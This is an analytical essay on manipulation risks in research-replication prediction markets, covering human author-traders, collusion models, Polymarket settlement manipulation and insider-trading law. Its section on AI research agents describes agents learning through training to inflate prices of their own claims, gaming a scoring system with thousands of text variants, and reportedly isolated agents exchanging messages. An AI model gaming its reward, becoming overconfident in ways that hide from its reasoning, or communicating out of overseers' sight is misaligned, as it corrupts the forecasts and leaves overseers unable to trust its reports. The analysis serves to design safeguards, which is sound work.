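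Google's traders were too optimistic about the company, especially about whether projects would finish on time. After allowing for other pricing errors, contracts on timely completion were overpriced by about 24 percentage points. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand or product quality, and prices on outside news leaned toward pessimism. At Koch, where traders bet on events they couldn't control, prices showed almost no bias. Ford's markets on car features were also too optimistic, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not separate this from a general preference for buying over selling.

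At Google, members of a project team and their friends made about 10% of trades and were more likely than others to bet on good outcomes. This pattern might suggest manipulation, because project deadlines were probably the outcomes that employees could influence most. These traders may instead have wanted to impress managers, or they may have believed in their own work.

Some of the evidence suggests honest optimism. Prices of contracts on good outcomes were three to four points higher just after Google's share price rose by 2%, and the effect faded within days. New employees were also more optimistic, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period. Strategic trading wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that several causes probably contributed.

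The optimistic prices are also poor evidence that employees manipulated the projects. If employees who bet that projects would finish on time had worked much harder to win, more projects would have done so and the contracts would not have been so overpriced. Google's prize budget of $10,000 a quarter came to only $25–100 per active trader, which gave employees little incentive to work harder.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which of Google's company goals would get a prediction market, so they could test whether a market changes a project's outcome. They dropped the plan because Google had too few suitable goals to detect any plausible effect. A replication market with a few dozen claims would also be too small for this test.

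In one anecdote, a market price changed the outcome it was forecasting. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and employees were betting heavily that it would fail again. Another executive joked about the bets at a company meeting, then announced changes to the search, and Google made the hire that quarter. A low price on a research claim could likewise prompt the author to send better materials, which would improve the test even if it made the earlier forecast wrong. But managers at four other companies shut down or restricted internal markets that had forecast trouble with projects, so authors may also try to stop markets on their own work.

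### When traders also decide the outcome

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, traders on opposite sides work against each other. Traders can also end up on the same side. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have private news and each vote on the outcome. A YES contract pays the average vote, which is $1 if both vote yes, 50 cents if they disagree, and nothing if both vote no.

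Alice trades first, starting from a price of 50%. Bob may then trade, with a probability that both know in advance. They then vote at the same time. Alice always votes for whatever makes her the most money. Bob does the same if he has traded, and otherwise votes according to his private news.

If Alice has raised the price, she earns more by voting yes, whatever Bob does. Bob can work this out from the price, so he knows that his vote will decide whether the contract pays $1 or 50 cents. Under the LMSR, if Alice has left the price below 80%, he makes more by buying until it is close to 100% and voting yes. Above 80%, he makes more by selling until the price returns to 50% and voting no.

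Alice can therefore set the price at exactly 80%. With b = $100, she spends $91.63 on YES contracts and makes $47 when both vote yes. Bob makes about $22.31. Together they take $69.31, the most the sponsor can lose, and neither needs to use their private news. If Alice had raised the price to 90%, Bob would have made more by voting against her ($51) than by agreeing ($10.54), and she would have lost $51.

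In this collusive equilibrium, Alice always moves the price to 80% if she thinks Bob's news is probably good and to 20% if she thinks it is probably bad, so the price reveals only that guess. In the other equilibrium, she expects Bob to stay out of the market and vote honestly. She then sets the price at the average vote she expects, so the price is informative. She still votes for the side she has bet on, even if her own news supports the other side.

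The equilibrium depends on how likely Bob is to trade. If that probability is above a threshold, Alice chooses the collusive price. For the LMSR, Chakraborty and Das's formulas give a threshold of 20% if Alice has no idea whether Bob's news is good or bad. If she is 75% sure that it is good, the threshold is only about 2%, because honest pricing would have her move the price above 80%, where even a small risk that Bob trades against her is costly.

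An author and a replicator can both affect the result of a replication. The author could raise the price, supply the materials that work best, and leave the replicator enough profit to motivate small decisions in favour of the claim. Unlike a collusion ring, they wouldn't need an agreement or repeated favours, because the replicator could tell from the price which result would pay.

The 2015 rule barred replicators from betting on their own replications and applied to 14 participants. It removes this incentive if everyone obeys it. The low thresholds suggest that organisers can't rely on the rule if replicators might trade secretly. But Chakraborty and Das's result depends on each trader controlling half of the outcome, and a replicator who follows a fixed protocol has much less control than that.

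### Contracts settled by a price that traders can move

Traders on Polymarket appear to have manipulated outcomes on a large scale in 2026. In February, Polymarket launched contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would be at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A trader with YES contracts can try to win by buying Bitcoin just before the period ends. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for such purchases, and for matching sales, on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

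After the Polymarket contracts launched, the imbalance between buying and selling Bitcoin on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%, even though the contracts seemed too small to justify manipulating Bitcoin's price. In the median period, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts, each worth at most a dollar, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The increase in the imbalance was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of periods when either side could still easily win. About a quarter of the price change in those close periods reversed within ten seconds of the end, whereas a change caused by genuine news would have lasted.

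Dai and colleagues then classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these periods, a side with a 90–100% chance just before the end lost 34% of the time if the late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because any large late order could overturn a result, whatever the trader's motive. But hedging is an unlikely explanation, since a trader who sold a nearly decided contract has almost no risk left to offset.

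Researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers selected the accounts for their profits, not by observing the same people trade on both exchanges, so the profits don't independently prove manipulation. The accounts only broke even in other periods, which is stronger evidence.

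Comparing contracts provides better evidence. For a fifteen-minute contract with the same settlement rule, the imbalance in late trading rose by only about 7%, and prices didn't measurably reverse. In August, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds could then move the settlement price only a sixth as far, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods over 79 days made $8,000 over the next 79 days. Some decline would be expected because the accounts were chosen for past success, but this one was very large.

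The comparison with replication is limited. Anyone with enough money can buy Bitcoin, and a new contract opens every five minutes. A replication happens once, over weeks or months, and an author usually needs the replicator's cooperation to influence its result. Dai and colleagues distinguish their contracts from those on elections or sport, whose outcomes they treat as outside the traders' control, and replication contracts fall somewhere between the two.

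In research markets too, a small change can determine the whole payout when the result is close to a threshold. Excluding three participants matters most when the p-value is close to 0.05, just as a late Bitcoin purchase matters most when the price is close to its starting level.

Some research contracts were closer to the Bitcoin case, because the 2015 organisers settled contracts on unfinished replications at the market price. An author who spent her whole $100 at the last moment would have raised that price from 50% to 82%. Her 149 contracts would then have paid about $122, a profit of $22 without any evidence about her claim, though she would have had to guess which replications would be late. Ford deliberately adopted this kind of settlement when it changed its car-feature markets to pay according to the final market price instead of focus groups' reactions.

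### Protecting the test

Macey (2026) argues that exchanges and the US regulator should refuse to list contracts on narrow outcomes that traders can influence or control. This would rule out a market on a test that the author runs herself. But if organisers applied the rule to every replication that an author might affect, few claims would be left to trade on, so they also need ways to make replications harder to influence.

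Independent replicators are the first safeguard. They shouldn't trade on the claim, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result. They also need everything required to repeat the study without the author's help. Organisers could require the author to deposit her materials before they list the claim, and refuse to list it if a neutral researcher can't follow the instructions. She could then no longer obstruct the replication by ignoring emails, although she could still leave out a detail that nobody else would think to ask about.

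The organisers should also fix the protocol before trading opens, including the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the test that decides the result. Approval by the replication teams didn't prevent every change in the 2015 markets. One replicator chose a different experiment between the survey and trading. In another case, researchers later switched to a different experiment and had no plans to run the one that traders had bet on. A market needs a rule for these changes, such as refunding all trades. Otherwise, an author who is losing could ask for a change to escape the loss.

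Authors should be free to report genuine errors after the results come out, but an appeal can also be worth money to them. If one appeal in ten succeeded, appealing would be worth $14.90 on average to an author whose 149 contracts had just become worthless. The organisers can reduce this incentive by having someone with no position in the market check every result in the same way, whether or not anybody complains.

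Running several replications reduces how much an author can gain by spoiling one. Suppose a real effect has a 90% chance of replicating in any one laboratory, and an author with 149 NO contracts can make one laboratory fail. If there is only one replication, spoiling it gains her $134 on average. With three independent replications and a majority rule, spoiling one lowers the chance of success only from 97% to 81%, so she gains $24 on average.

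Under a majority rule, one laboratory still decides the whole payout when the others are evenly split. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock identify the same problem when judges vote on a yes-or-no outcome. The market could instead pay the fraction of replications that succeed, which with three laboratories limits the effect of any one of them to 33 cents per contract. The better rule depends on how likely the claim is to replicate. If each replication has an even chance of success, spoiling one reduces the expected payout by 25 cents under the majority rule and 17 cents under the fractional rule. If each has a 90% chance, the reductions are 16 cents and 30 cents, so the majority rule does better. Neither rule helps much if all three laboratories use the same faulty materials.

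Extra replications also reduce honest mistakes. Dreber and colleagues suggest that when a highly priced finding failed to replicate, the replication may have been at fault. They estimate that a hypothesis could still have up to an 80% chance of being true after a failed replication, although the median was about 6%.

The results also have to stay secret while people can trade. In the 2015 markets, replicators already knew eight of the results when the first round closed and one when the second round closed. All the replicators had promised not to share results. A trader who knew a result could have turned $100 into $149 in a market still priced at 50%.

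Starting each replication after trading closes would remove the risk of leaks, but traders would hold their positions throughout the test and have a strong incentive to interfere with it. Finishing the replication before trading opens would prevent interference, but somebody might reveal the result. Organisers could avoid both problems by collecting the data first and leaving it unanalysed until the market closes. They would have to pay for the replication before they had a forecast, so this wouldn't work if they used market prices to choose which claims to test.

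## Markets made up of AI research agents

A company could automate almost every role in a research prediction market. Suppose it runs 1,000 AI agents that look for better ways to train image-recognition software. Each agent writes up its findings as claims, trades on its own and other agents' claims, and gets more computing time if its claims have high prices. The company might also copy the agents that make the most money, or use prices as a reward in training. These agents would be author-traders with an outside payoff, like the psychologist who published the walking study, except that the company sets the payoff.

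No market made up of AI research agents appears to be operating as of October 2026, but researchers have tested parts of one. Programs have traded on whether human scientists' findings will replicate, language models have traded using facts an experimenter gave them, and agents have done research without a market. Ordinary investors are also starting to use AI traders. Robinhood, a US trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*).

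### Programs that trade on replications

A team based mainly at Pennsylvania State University has built replication markets whose traders are small trained programs, much simpler than language models. *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic design. Each program represents one paper in the training data, whose replication result is already known. If that paper replicated, the program buys only YES contracts, and if it didn't, only NO. The system describes each new paper with a set of numbers (41 in later versions) covering features such as p-values, the number of authors and the journal. A program buys a contract if the new paper is similar enough to its own to put the program's valuation above the current price. The LMSR sets the price, which reflects how closely the new paper resembles earlier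 ones that did or didn't replicate.

In the first results, reported in *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (2021), the system classified 89.4% of findings correctly, but that figure covers only about a third of the papers tested, as Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*. The trading programs don't trade on a paper that is too unlike the ones they were trained on, so the rest had no forecast. If those papers were classified by coin toss, overall accuracy would be about 63%.

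Later tests were less impressive. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot with 12 replications. No program traded in five of the markets, and the programs' prices were on the correct side of 50% in only two of the other seven.

The same team then ran markets on 30 replications in six fields, with programs trained on 402 earlier results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports the final prices. When the programs traded alone, they priced every claim between 61% and 76%, in effect predicting that all 30 would replicate, but only 17 did. The average price was barely higher for the claims that replicated (67%) than for those that failed (66%).

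Adding human researchers to these markets didn't help much. The mixed markets correctly forecast 16 of the 30 claims, although their prices were slightly closer to the outcomes on average (0.45 away, compared with 0.47). In the three fields that also had human-only markets, people correctly forecast nine of 15 claims, the programs eight and the mixed markets seven. These counts treat a claim priced at 23% as a forecast of failure, although the paper lists it as a forecast of success, apparently by mistake. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

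In the pilot, the programs began to trade once people did in four of the five markets where they hadn't traded on their own. A program's valuation of a contract can depend partly on the current price, so an author might be able to set off other purchases by making a small one. Nakshatri and colleagues also show that the price can swing back and forth indefinitely when a paper is near the boundary between buying and not buying. The final price would then depend on when trading stopped.

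An author may be able to manipulate a market without trading in it. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) uses the programs' final price as a score for each paper, so authors would benefit outside the market from a high price if readers used the score to choose what to read. Since the price depends on measurable features of the text, an author might raise it by changing those features without improving the study, for example by acknowledging a funder. A human author would probably try one or two versions, but an AI agent with access to the programs could try thousands and submit the one with the highest price.

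### Language models as traders

Galanis tested whether language models can learn from each other's trades. He ran 4,076 markets, each with three agents that started with £1,000 and took turns trading. The market maker set prices using the LMSR with b = £100, as in the 2015 replication markets. The agents bet on whether an invented company's profits would pass a certain level. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts about the company's sales. Each agent knew some of these facts, and together they always knew enough to work out the answer.

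In the easiest version, the answer was yes if at least two of the three facts were true, and all three were true. The first agent knows that one fact is true, so it should move the price to 75%. The second agent can infer from that price what the first one knew, and it knows that its own fact is true, so it should move the price to nearly 100%.

In the hardest version, the answer was yes only if exactly two of the three facts were true. All three were true again, so the correct price was zero. Each agent knew every fact except the one matching its own place in the trading order, so the first two agents should both choose 50%. The third agent then has to work out whether the third fact is true. If it were false, the second agent could have inferred from the first agent's price of 50% that the second fact was true, because the first agent would have chosen zero if the second and third facts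 were both false. The second agent already knew the first fact was true, so it would have raised the price to nearly 100%. Because it chose 50%, the third agent can infer that all three facts are true.

The typical market put almost 100% on the correct outcome in the two easier versions, but only 73% in the third and 50% in the hardest. These markets used eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models did better in the three easier versions, and their prices ended within ten points of the truth in all 144 markets of the second version. In the hardest version, only 17% of markets ended that close to the truth, and another 66% ended close to 50%. More capable models have come out since, but the April models were no better at the hardest version than the best of the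 earlier ones, which succeeded 22% of the time.

The hardest version resembles a problem with author-traders. An author who knows about a failed attempt but profits from a high price may do best to leave the price at 50%. Other traders can discover what she knows only by asking why she didn't trade. Galanis's agents had trouble with that kind of reasoning even though they knew exactly what facts the others had.

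His results on strategic behaviour are harder to apply. He told some agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, and others to maximise it over all rounds and consider how their trades would affect other agents. The different instructions made no measurable difference to accuracy. In theory, fully rational traders would produce this result, but so would agents that couldn't plan ahead.

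Galanis looked for signs of planning in the agents' messages. Every agent wrote a private explanation that it could read in later rounds, and in some markets it could also post a public comment. The explanations averaged 84 words and the comments 40. Another model judged whether each public comment revealed what the agent knew, withheld it or contradicted it.

The first two agents in the trading order did not become more open after their last trade, even though they then had nothing to lose by telling the truth. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and comments were more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Comments in round 6 were more truthful even when the agents knew that the market would last nine rounds. The agents seem to have reacted to the round numbers without working out when their own trading would end.

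This is some evidence that these models weren't good at elaborate bluffs, but it doesn't show that AI author-traders would be honest. Galanis's agents hadn't produced any claims and gained nothing from a high price. An author agent with an outside payoff could buy YES on its last turn, which takes no planning.

He also varied the opening price between 30%, 50% and 70%, which is a little like letting a manipulator trade first. On average, the opening price made no difference to the final accuracy, but it mattered in the hardest version. These agents held facts that settled the question, though. Agents trading on a research claim would often have only the paper, so they would have less reason to correct a false price.

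### Many accounts with one opinion

A company can open another account for an agent at almost no cost, so any rule that gives money or influence to each account becomes much easier to exploit. Even if nobody cheats, separate agents can cause trouble because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the agents' errors are all of similar size and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates is then as accurate as the average of

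n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand agents are worth about two independent traders. Even if ρ is only 0.1, they are worth about ten. A market price isn't exactly an average, but extra copies can't supply information that none of them has.

Copies of an agent can still add money to a market. If every account starts with $100, a thousand copies can bet $100,000 on what may be a single opinion. In Nakshatri and colleagues' model, programs that never run out of money and never stop buying drive the price towards 100% if YES buyers outnumber NO buyers by even one. In such a market, adding copies of an agent could change which way the price moves.

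Shared errors also make false prices less likely to be corrected. If the author is a copy of the model that most other traders use, the mistake that made the claim look sound to the author will probably mislead them too, so they won't bet against it. Using different models should help, but the evidence for this is slight. In Galanis's first set of markets, teams with a wider mix of abilities made smaller errors in the worst cases, but the typical market was no more accurate.

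Agents remove one obstacle to correcting a manipulated price, the cost of reading the paper. In the earlier example, where an author had pushed the price to 70.7%, an hour spent on the paper was worth only about $2 to a sceptic. Few researchers would work for that, but most of it would be profit for an agent that could read the paper for ten cents' worth of computing. If enough agents with independent judgement were willing to trade, small pushes to a price might not last as long as they did on Manifold.

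### Learning to manipulate without a plan

A human author who pushes up a price usually does so knowingly, but training can teach an agent to do it without any intention to deceive. Suppose a company rewards an agent with its trading profit plus k times the final price of its claim, where k = b = $100. The claim has an even chance of holding up, the market opens at 50%, and the agent starts out honest, apart from small random errors.

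If the agent happens to push the price up to 51%, it gains $1 from the higher price and loses 2 cents on average from trading. If it happens to push the price down to 49%, it is $1.02 worse off. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward, so this agent will gradually buy more. For a claim with a chance q of holding up, the average gain from raising the price p slightly further, per unit of price, is

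k − b(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

At p = q, this equals k, and it shrinks as the trading losses grow. Suppose each round of training shifts the agent's usual price by five points for every dollar that one more point would have earned.

| Rounds of training | Agent's usual price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 70% |

The price levels off at 70.7%, the price an author deliberately maximizing the same payoff would choose. Real training is noisier, but the reward favors changes in the same direction.

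The same reward could also change the agent's opinion. An agent that overestimates its own claims will buy more YES contracts, so training on the price favours overestimation. The agent might then give its claim a 70% chance as its honest best estimate, in which case looking for lies would not uncover the problem.

Trading losses restrain the agent only if they are part of the reward. Prices are available immediately, but a replication may take months. If the company trains its agents on the price before contracts settle and never adds the losses later, nothing in the reward discourages buying. An agent with a $100 account would learn to spend all of it and push the price to 82%.

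Play money raises a similar problem, because an agent has no living expenses. Galanis's agents lost an average of £46 each per market, but every market started afresh, so the losses had no effect on later ones. An agent's balance affects its behaviour if it influences training, future budgets or which agents the company copies. The Penn State system uses profits this way during training, deleting unprofitable programs and making altered copies of the most profitable ones.

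Selecting for profit is safer than selecting for high prices, because a trader can't profit for long from being wrong about settled claims. But it can favour gamblers if each agent has only a few settled bets. Suppose 100 agents face even-chance claims priced at 50%. Fifty correctly decide not to trade, and each of the others spends $100 on YES in a separate market. About 25 of these gamblers make $49 and about 25 lose their $100. If the company copies the most profitable quarter of its agents, it will copy only gamblers, even though each bet loses $25.50 on average.

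### More claims than tests

SCORE could test only a small share of its claims, and trading was sparse too. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports that 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on the 300 claims in the programme's first round, fewer than six trades per claim. AI agents could make far more trades, but they could also write far more claims.

If the market refunds trades on untested claims, testing one claim in ten makes the outside payoff count for ten times as much, for AI and human authors alike. A company that lets its agents produce ten times as many claims without paying for more tests therefore makes manipulation more attractive to all of them.

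Claims in computing can be cheap to test. For example, somebody can rerun the author's code to check a claim that a new training method reduces a program's errors on a fixed set of images. At $2 a run, testing 1,000 claims would cost $2,000, and contracts could settle the same day. Fast settlement would also make it possible to use trading losses in training the agents.

But rerunning a study's code may not show whether its method works. Chakravorti and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the same data and code, from replicability, which means getting a consistent result from new data. An agent could try twenty random starting points for its program, keep the luckiest and write that choice into the code. Every rerun would then give the same result, even if the method didn't work. Testing with new starting points and new images would expose this,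 often with little extra effort. For the walking study, a proper test would still need new participants and several weeks.

Agents seem to be better at making research run than at making it convincing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 in two case studies, using unpublished research questions from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A market that settled by rerunning code might have paid out on work like this. Two cases can't show how often that would happen, and newer models may do better.

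It is also unclear how well current agents would judge such work as traders. The Penn State programs could hardly separate good claims from bad, but they used a short list of features and ran in 2023. Chakravorti and colleagues cite more recent work in which groups of language models matched or came close to the accuracy of human forecasting crowds. Nobody seems to have tested whether such groups are as accurate when they judge research by other AI agents.

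### Adding up the prices

A company with thousands of claims on its market might want a single number for how much science its agents are producing. To get one, it could add up the prices. If every price is a correct probability, the sum equals the expected number of true claims, so 100 claims priced at 60% count as 60 discoveries.

This total can rise while the share of true claims falls. Suppose the company pays its agents according to the total, so that each claim has an outside payoff of $100 times its price. An agent that trades last on a claim with b = $100 will then push the price to the square root of the claim's true chance, as in the earlier example where k equals b. The table compares three batches, each made up of claims with the same chance of being true.

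| Batch | Share true | Number true | Sum of honest prices | Sum of pushed prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 careful claims | 60% | 60 | 60 | 77 |
| 400 quicker claims | 25% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 400 careless claims | 10% | 40 | 40 | 126 |

Moving from the first batch to the second might be reasonable. The company gets 40 more true claims, but three quarters of the batch is now false and someone has to find the false claims. The higher share of false claims would be visible in the average honest price, which would fall from 60% to 25%. Moving from the first batch to the third is worse, because the company gets 20 fewer true claims. The loss would be visible in honest prices, but the sum of pushed prices rises by more than 60%.

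A claim that nobody reads also adds half a discovery to the sum if the market maker opens every claim at 50%. In the Penn State pilot, five of the 12 claims stayed at 50% when the programs traded alone, because no program had bought a contract on them. An agent could add 500 to the sum by listing a thousand unreadable claims, without making a trade.

Authors can inflate the sum of prices even more with trivial claims. A thousand claims that everyone knows to be true add almost 1,000 to the sum, while a risky discovery priced at 30% adds only 0.3. Using the average price instead would remove the reward for quantity, but it would encourage authors to leave their weaker claims off the market.

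### What the company can observe

A company can watch AI agents far more closely than a university could watch its staff. It can record every trade, draft and failed experiment, which would reveal the unreported attempts that give human authors an advantage over other traders. It can also give agents fixed identities, keep authors and traders on separate systems, and read any reasoning they write down. Galanis could compare private messages with public comments in thousands of markets, while organisers of human markets rarely see what traders say in private.

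The company can also run experiments that would be impossible with people. To find out whether an outside payoff affects an author's trades, it can offer the payoff to one copy of the agent but not to another, then compare the prices they choose. If one stops at 70.7% and the other at 50%, the payoff explains the difference. But an agent that learned to buy during training may do so with or without the payoff, so the company would also need to compare it with a version from before the training.

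Agents that are meant to be separate may still communicate. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages. Even good records of an agent's reasoning may not explain its trades. If training has made an agent overconfident about its own claims, its private reasoning may contain only sincere but mistaken arguments that they are true.

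## Who may trade, and what must be disclosed

An author who knows that her experiment once failed can correct the price of her claim when nobody else can, but she may also have the most to gain from leaving it wrong. Organisers who let authors trade accept this conflict of interest in exchange for knowledge they would lose by keeping authors out.

### Why Hanson wants authors to bet

In *Bets As Signals of Article Quality*, Hanson compares his markets with a proposal from Harry Crane, who hosts a probability seminar at Rutgers. Crane wants readers to judge a paper by the bet its authors offer on it, not by the journal that publishes it. The authors put money in escrow, choose the odds and say what would count as a successful replication. A challenger can then put up the matching stake. The winner takes both stakes, minus the cost of the replication.

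Suppose an author stakes $9,000 against a challenger's $3,000, and $2,000 of the total pays for the replication. The winner receives the remaining $10,000. The author gains $1,000 if her claim holds and loses $9,000 if it fails, so she needs a 90% chance of success to break even. The challenger gains $7,000 if the claim fails and loses $3,000 if it holds, so he should accept only if he thinks the claim has less than a 70% chance of holding. If nobody accepts, readers can't conclude that other researchers put the chance at 90%. Some may think it is 75% and decline because they would expect to lose money.

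Crane argues that such bets would discourage misleading papers, make use of what authors know, and protect surprising results from a mistaken consensus. Hanson replies that authors would usually trade in an open market too. Other traders will expect them to buy and will push the price down to compensate, so an author who stays away makes her claim look bad. He also thinks a private bet is harder to interpret, because its size depends on the author's wealth and dislike of risk. A friend could also accept the bet, and the two would then risk only the $2,000 for the replication between them, while readers saw a $9,000 commitment.

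Not trading looks worse for an author when more of the other authors trade. Suppose 30 of 100 authors each have a claim with a 25% chance of replicating, and the other 70 each have a claim with a 60% chance. If all 70 buy and the 30 don't, everyone can tell that an author who didn't trade has a weak claim. If only half of the 70 buy, the claims of authors who didn't trade have an average chance of 44%, only slightly below the overall average of 50%.

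In SCORE's markets, an author's absence would have meant even less. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) report in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* that 478 forecasters had signed up when the first surveys began. Even if each had written one of the programme's 3,000 papers, more than four in five papers would have had no author in the market.

### What other traders lose

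Authors who trade can drive other traders away. In the market with b = $100 that opens at 50%, an author who knows about a failed attempt lowers the price of her claim to 25%. A reader who doesn't know about it thinks 50% was right and buys until the price is back to 50%. He expects to gain about $14 but loses $13 on average. She expects to gain the same amount, so he, rather than the sponsor, has in effect paid for her information, and the forecast is no better than before. After a few losses like this, he may stop trading.

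Losing skilled outsiders could make a market less accurate. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites research in which Gómez-Cram and colleagues credit much of the accuracy of prediction markets to skilled outsiders, rather than to insiders or the crowd as a whole. That research concerns large exchanges. In a replication market, the skilled outsiders would be people who are good at judging papers they didn't write, and there may be only a few of them.

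Macey and Enriques, who are law professors, also describe a reason to worry less about stock market insiders, but it applies less well to replication markets. Many stock investors trade because their savings or spending plans have changed, and they get a better price if an insider is trading in the opposite direction. Buyers in a replication market can get a better price too. After the author has lowered the price to 25%, $10 buys 35 YES contracts instead of 19. But people buy contracts on anagrams because they think the price is wrong, not because their plans have changed, and they are most likely to think it is wrong when an author has just moved it.

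The author's profit also depends on her leaving the failed attempt out of her paper. If she had reported it, readers could have lowered the price without her. Letting her bet against her own claim therefore pays her for an omission that journals and funders want to discourage.

### Four rules compared

Organisers could exclude authors, publish their trades, limit how much they may bet, or let them bet only in favour of their own claims. The table shows the price an author would choose if she had a $100 account and traded last in a market that opened at 50%. The author who puts the probability at 25% knows about a failed attempt, and the one who puts it at 77% has privately repeated her experiment successfully. Any outside payoff is $100 times the final price.

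| Author's belief | Outside payoff | No restriction | Excluded | $20 limit | Only in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | 25% | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 25% | Yes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | No | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | Yes | 71% | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| 77% | No | 77% | 50% | 59% | 77% |
| 77% | Yes | 82% | 50% | 59% | 82% |

Excluding authors from trading works best against an author who has no special knowledge but wants a high price. It also protects other traders from people who know more than they do. But it leaves the price about 25 points too high when the author has bad news and 27 points too low when she has good news. An excluded author can also trade through another account or a friendly colleague.

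With a $20 limit, the uninformed author pushes the price nine points instead of 21. She still keeps about two thirds of her net gain ($7.39 instead of $11.30), because the first few points cost her least. The limit also stops an author with good news from raising the price above 59%.

If authors may bet only in favour of their claims, they can't profit by publishing results they expect to fail or by spoiling a replication. They can still push the price up as much as they could without the restriction. The rule also stops an author from betting against her claim when she has bad news about it and nothing to gain from a high price, although she might have been the most useful trader in the market.

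Hanson describes a version of this rule with a fixed standard, under which an article could count as reliable as long as its author, or anyone else, offered to bet on it at 19 to 1. An author who privately thought her claim had an even chance of replicating would lose $900 on average if she staked $1,900 against $100 and a replication was attempted. That should deter most people. But if only one claim in ten is tested and the bet is otherwise void, her average loss is $90, which may be a reasonable price for a mark of quality.

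Publishing authors' trades doesn't restrict them, so an author may at first choose the same price as she would with no restriction. Other traders can then discount her purchases if they know what she gains from a high price. Hanson suggests that markets could publicly mark authors' offers. But an author with bad news would then have to bet against her own paper in front of her colleagues, and most probably wouldn't do that for an expected gain of $13. Disclosure could therefore have much the same effect as a rule against selling.

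None of these rules reveals the failed attempt when its author wants a high price. She doesn't want to trade, so the price stays at 50% under every rule. Organisers could learn about the attempt only by asking her.

### What the replication projects required

In their 2012 and 2014 markets, Dreber and colleagues barred 14 participants from trading on the 15 studies they were helping to replicate, and all replicators agreed to keep their results secret until the market closed. The article describes no such rule for original authors. The traders were psychologists, from graduate students to professors, so they could have included original authors, but the article doesn't report whether they did.

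Treating replicators and authors differently makes some sense, because a replicator may already know the result that will settle the contract, while an author can only make a better guess than other people. The difference is harder to justify if the author has sent materials to the replicators or advised them on the procedure, since she can then affect the result.

SCORE recruited even more widely. Dreber's *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) invites scholars, their students and "any other interested parties". Neither the invitation's main terms nor the article by Gordon and colleagues sets out a rule for original authors. The organisers recruited through mailing lists, Twitter and blogs, and 80% of those who completed the first survey worked in academia. The programme included 3,000 papers, so some forecasters may well have come across their own papers.

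Gordon and colleagues offer a little evidence on whether such people would be too generous. Participants predicted an average replication rate of 48.7% in the fields that interested them and 45.6% in other fields. The researchers also compared insiders and outsiders on the same field and found a significant difference only in economics. A few points of optimism about a whole field would do little damage, but people may be more attached to their own papers than to their discipline.

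### Misappropriation and the Santos case

In 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, had to decide how to treat traders with inside knowledge. A company director who trades shares on secret news breaches a duty to the shareholders. Event contracts have no shareholders, as lawyers at Blank Rome explain in the National Law Review. The CFTC therefore relies on misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source.

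Under CFTC rules, a trader has to reveal private information only if one of her own statements would otherwise be misleading, according to The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026). Macey and Enriques add that when the CFTC adopted its main anti-fraud rule, it rejected any requirement that traders have equal information.

Three of the CFTC's first four cases involved information that belonged to someone else. The agency accused a soldier of using classified plans to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, and a Google engineer of betting on the company's unpublished search rankings. A White House teleprompter operator, who had bet on which words the president would use, agreed to give up $107,539 in profits and pay a $65,000 penalty.

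George Santos, a former congressman, bet on whether he himself would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), the CFTC found that Santos began buying YES contracts on 12 February. Ten days later, he asked his followers what kind of suit he should wear to the address, the price rose sharply, and he sold all his contracts.

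The next day, he posted that his journey had become a nightmare, and the price fell. A few hours later he insisted in a video that he would be there, and the price recovered. About 40 minutes after that, he started buying NO. On the day of the address, he wrote that he was watching it from an airport. The price of NO rose, and he sold again. He profited on both positions without holding either until settlement.

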